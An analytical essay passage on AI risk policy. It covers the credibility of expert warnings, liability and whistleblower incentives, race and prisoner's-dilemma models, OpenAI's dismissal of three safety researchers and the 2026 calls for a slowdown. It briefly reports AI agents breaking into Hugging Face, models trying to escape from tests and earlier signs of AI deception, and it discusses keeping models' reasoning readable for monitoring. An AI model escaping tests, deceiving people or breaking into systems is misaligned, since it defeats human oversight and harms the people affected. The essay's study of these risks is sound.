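*Cassandra's Curse*, by the economist Philippe Colo (2021), models this difference in interests mathematically. The title refers to the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. In the main example, climate change, several people or countries choose how much to emit, and each benefits from its own emissions but suffers from the total. An expert knows how severe the damage will be and wants what is best for everyone together. The expert can only tell them how severe it will be, and they cannot check whether that is true.

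Each emitter ignores the harm it does to the others, so it emits too much even when it knows how severe the danger is. The expert wants everyone to cut back further than they would choose to, and so has a reason to exaggerate. The emitters know that if they believed an alarming message, the expert would send it whether or not the danger was severe, so they ignore every message and rely on what they thought before.

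Colo proves that the expert cannot convey any information to the emitters if their number, *N*, is at least ½(1 + *b*/*a*), where *a* is the mildest possible severity and *b* the worst. If the worst case is nine times as bad as the mildest, five emitters are enough to block all information. If damage rises no faster than the square of emissions, two are enough. Everyone would be better off with an expert who wanted only what the emitters would choose for themselves, because the emitters would believe that expert. Colo calls this a second tragedy of the commons.

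He acknowledges that his case is extreme. Real experts publish their data, rivals check it, and those who exaggerate may lose influence later. But the model explains why good intentions don't make a warning credible, and why warnings meet more suspicion when they come with more burdensome requests. When Anthropic's leaders warn about AI and ask for rules that would bind their competitors, Sacks calls it regulatory capture.

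*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* applies similar reasoning to two AI developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. Both set the threshold for acting too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so they don't act together even when a warning is compelling. If one of them shares only its most alarming results, the other stops trusting what it shares.

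A warning is most credible in this model when the rival will soon be able to verify the evidence itself. Suppose Anthropic told OpenAI that models of a certain size try to escape from tests. OpenAI would be more likely to believe the warning if it were about to train such a model, because it would soon catch any exaggeration. The earliest warnings, which leave the most time to act, would therefore be the least believable.

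Outside evaluators working inside several companies could help by confirming a warning before a rival could. METR has begun to do this at Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic does not share its model designs with METR, and OpenAI redacted some of what METR could report, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation.

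Premature alarms can also make later ones harder to raise. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls this *The Lemoine Effect*, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's models was sentient. The most easily alarmed person speaks first, when the technology is still too weak to justify the alarm. Others rightly dismiss the claim, then keep dismissing it after the technology improves.

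The Hugging Face break-in led to lawsuits, bills in Congress and calls for a slowdown, whereas the world did nothing after earlier signs of deception by AI models, according to the same website. The break-in was much harder to dismiss than a forecast because the victim itself had reported the theft.

### When a warning becomes evidence

Someone has to write a warning down before a company can act on it, and a lawyer may later read it to a jury. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that no industry has documented its own foreseeable risks as loudly as AI. Negligence often depends on what a company could have foreseen, and punitive damages on whether it knew of a danger and went ahead. VandeHei and Allen therefore expect companies' chief lawyers to push for less candour.

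Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $500 million, and victims could prove negligence 30 percent of the time. The developer expects to pay $15 million. A frank internal memo would halve the chance of an accident, because staff would fix some of the problems, but it would double the victims' chance of winning if one happened anyway. The developer would still expect to pay $15 million, so it gains nothing from a memo that saves outsiders $25 million on average. If the memo also exposed the developer to punitive damages, the developer would be better off without it.

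Strict liability would change this calculation, because victims would no longer need the memo to win. If the developer always had to pay for the harm, the memo would cut its expected bill from $50 million to $25 million. This advantage of Weil's approach has little to do with punishing careful companies. But his proposed punitive damages would bring back some of the problem if juries based them on what a company's staff had written.

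VandeHei and Allen also give the defence developers are likely to offer, that they spoke openly about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. That may help when the warnings were general and public, since a chief executive's remark that AI could end humanity is little evidence of whether a particular test was careless. An engineer's note that agents reached the internet last Tuesday is much stronger evidence, and it is also much more useful for preventing an accident. Lawyers therefore have the most reason to discourage specific warnings like the engineer's, which are the most valuable kind.

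Staying silent is also legally risky. A company can be liable for failing to warn its customers, and investors can sue if it hides a serious risk from them in a prospectus. These duties mostly protect people who deal with the company, so they do little for anyone else.

Aviation offers a partial solution. In American suits for damages, claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could encourage developers to let evaluators speak freely. Victims would still need access to the developer's own records. Otherwise, the rule would also protect careless companies.

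### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An employee's personal risk is usually simpler than a company's legal risk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang had helped promote "pacing" AI development so that safety research could catch up.

The dispute began on September 1, when the technology news site The Information reported, based on a leak, that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni had been urging companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could no longer read.

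According to the Hindustan Times reprint, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was the source of the leak, and they wanted to see the researchers' Signal messages with him. Some of those messages had disappeared automatically. A week later, the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

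OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On October 9 it said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

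The researchers tell a different story:

- Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying which messages it objected to. He was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared.
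- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. She also said that using Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason for the dismissals. Her answers leave the main reason unclear.

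Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, especially if the work involves sharing information and nobody has said exactly how much is allowed. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for not giving details. In an open letter, the three researchers asked the company to keep its promises about outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable and support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it strongly agreed.

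Whoever is right, employees who can't tell which rule their three former colleagues broke have a reason to avoid anything similar, including legitimate conversations with METR. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. That evidence comes from one side of the dispute, but frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it publicly.

Many outsiders assumed that OpenAI had fired the researchers for whistleblowing. Representative Greg Casar said it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this suspicion reasonable given OpenAI's record, citing Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who says OpenAI used a pretext to dismiss him after he took security concerns to its board. Mowshowitz also accepted that OpenAI might have had a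 good reason it couldn't share. The letter asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, and publishing them would probably reassure employees more than further statements of support.

### What the law protects

American law gives AI employees patchy protection if they report a danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that there is no single federal whistleblower law. Government employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Private employees usually have protection only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports that someone has broken the law, but many of the worst dangers from AI are not illegal.

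California's SB 53 covers reports of danger only if the risk meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. An OpenAI employee who warned in June that agents might break into another company could have struggled to show that the danger was that large.

Contracts can also silence people. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

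Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections in an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to fast-track his own bill in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

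The Act might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers much. It mainly covers reports to the government or within the company, so it would probably not cover conversations with a nonprofit evaluator. Employees would still have to show that a report led to their dismissal, which is difficult when the company gives another reason.

Such laws lower *C*, what a person loses by seeming wrong, but they don't raise *R*. American securities law does both. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. The whistleblower only has to prove that a company broke a rule, so he or she doesn't have to wait for a disaster. A similar scheme for AI would require clear safety rules and much larger fines. Thirty percent of California's largest fine for one violation would be $300,000, far less than the value of the shares Kokotajlo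 was prepared to lose.

### A race in which caution loses

A company may not stop even if it believes a warning. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained why in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

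In the model, a team's behaviour depends partly on its enmity, *e*, which is how much it dislikes a rival winning. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the team behind would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *L* to overtake, and that would then be its chance of winning without a disaster. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worth it as long as *s* is no more than *L*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *L*/*e*, or to the maximum of 1 if *L*/*e* is higher.

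With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own, because a team that knows its rival is close behind also knows how far it must cut safety to stay ahead.

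*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when all developers immediately publish every finding about capabilities. Nobody can then get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would choose together. This is compatible with the earlier result that knowing where a rival stands encourages a team to race, because sharing every discovery also removes the prize for winning.

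### The price of pausing alone

A simpler game shows what liability would have to do. Two developers each decide whether to pause for safety work or continue. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 6 each | Developer 0, rival 10 |
| **Developer continues** | Developer 10, rival 0 | 3 each |

Continuing is more profitable whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, a developer makes $10 billion by continuing and $6 billion by pausing. If the rival continues, it makes $3 billion by continuing and nothing by pausing. Both developers therefore continue and make $3 billion each, although each would make $6 billion if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

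Now suppose a developer expects to pay a penalty if it continues. If the penalty is more than $4 billion, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Between $3 billion and $4 billion, a developer would pause if its rival continued, but continue if its rival paused. A penalty below $3 billion doesn't change the developer's choice.

If continuing creates a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion harm, the developer's expected penalty is $10 billion, provided it always has to pay for the full harm. In practice, victims may not be able to prove their case, and the developer's assets are limited.

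| What the developer would have to pay | Expected penalty | Would both developers pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, every time | $10 billion | Yes |
| Everything, but victims prove their case 30 percent of the time | $3 billion | No |
| At most $100 billion, every time | $1 billion | No |
| At most $100 billion, and victims prove their case 30 percent of the time | $0.3 billion | No |

In the last row, liability would make pausing the best choice only if the chance of harm exceeded 13 percent. Making cases easier to prove would help only a little, because the limit on assets matters more.

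The penalty must also apply to both developers. If only American courts imposed it, an American developer might pause and earn nothing while a Chinese one continued and earned $10 billion. Governments may see the choice differently because a company can lose only what it owns, while a government has to care about its citizens' lives and so bears much more of the harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium on superintelligence.

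*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both model races in which developers share the risk of catastrophe. The second predicts that a limited disaster would change the race little, even if it frightened everyone, unless it also led governments to make developers liable, because the winner would otherwise still take nearly everything. The shock could even speed developers up if they rated their own chances above their rivals'.

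### Would fear of death be enough?

People often say that AI developers' leaders have enough incentive to prevent an extinction-level disaster because they would die in it too. That threat doesn't depend on anyone proving a case in court, and bankruptcy offers no escape from it.

But a leader who pauses alone removes only part of the danger. Suppose two developers each add one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. If the rival continues, pausing cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 1 percent and costs the company $3 billion in profit. A founder who owns a tenth of the company gives up $300 million. American regulators typically value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000. A founder who valued their own life a hundred times as highly would still continue.

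People accept such risks in return for much less. About one in a hundred people who try to climb Everest dies, though climbers mostly endanger themselves.

The mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that ignorance doesn't explain the leaders' behaviour either. He notes that Altman has spoken of "lights out for all of us" and that Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. He suggests four motives for continuing: someone else will build it anyway, it is better for humanity if the leader's own company gets there first, the company can handle the danger, and there is money to be made in the short term.

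The second motive can make fear of death a reason to race. If a leader thinks their own AI would have a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and a rival's would have a 15 percent chance, they have a good reason to finish first, even if they care only about survival. If the rival believes the reverse, both will hurry, though at least one of them is wrong.

Some people also think the benefits justify a considerable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in order to continue developing AI. He put his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

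The leaders' own mortality still gives them a reason to want everybody to slow down, even when it isn't enough to make one of them stop alone.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026, many people inside AI companies asked for that. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In late July, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the American government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They said that competitive pressure prevented any one company from slowing down alone. By October nearly 1,400 people had signed, which Wang guessed was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading developers.

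In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He kept his job, which suggests that Anthropic tolerated very alarming public statements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

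On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. Two days later, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited the prisoner's dilemma, saying "We can't pause" because China wouldn't.

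Trump's question could also support the opposite conclusion. A warning is easier to believe when it would cost the person giving it a lot of money, but asking for a rule costs much less than obeying one. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that technology companies often say one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits.

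Actual pauses are better evidence of what a company believes. OpenAI paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face break-in. In the autumn it cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Both decisions came after its agents had misbehaved in ways that threatened its business, so they don't show that it would stop for a danger that had not yet appeared.

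Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that set out his proposals for a federal law, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

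The delay was less costly than pausing in the game, where a developer that pauses alone earns nothing. Anthropic could still sell its existing models, and its smaller-scale research continued. The delay therefore shows only that a leading developer can afford a short pause.

The training delay may also have achieved little by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. In Gan's model, too, one developer's restraint doesn't slow the race, because the others still gain just as much by speeding up. Three racing developers in the model get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. That would give researchers more than four extra years to work on safety, though the figures depend on uncertain assumptions.
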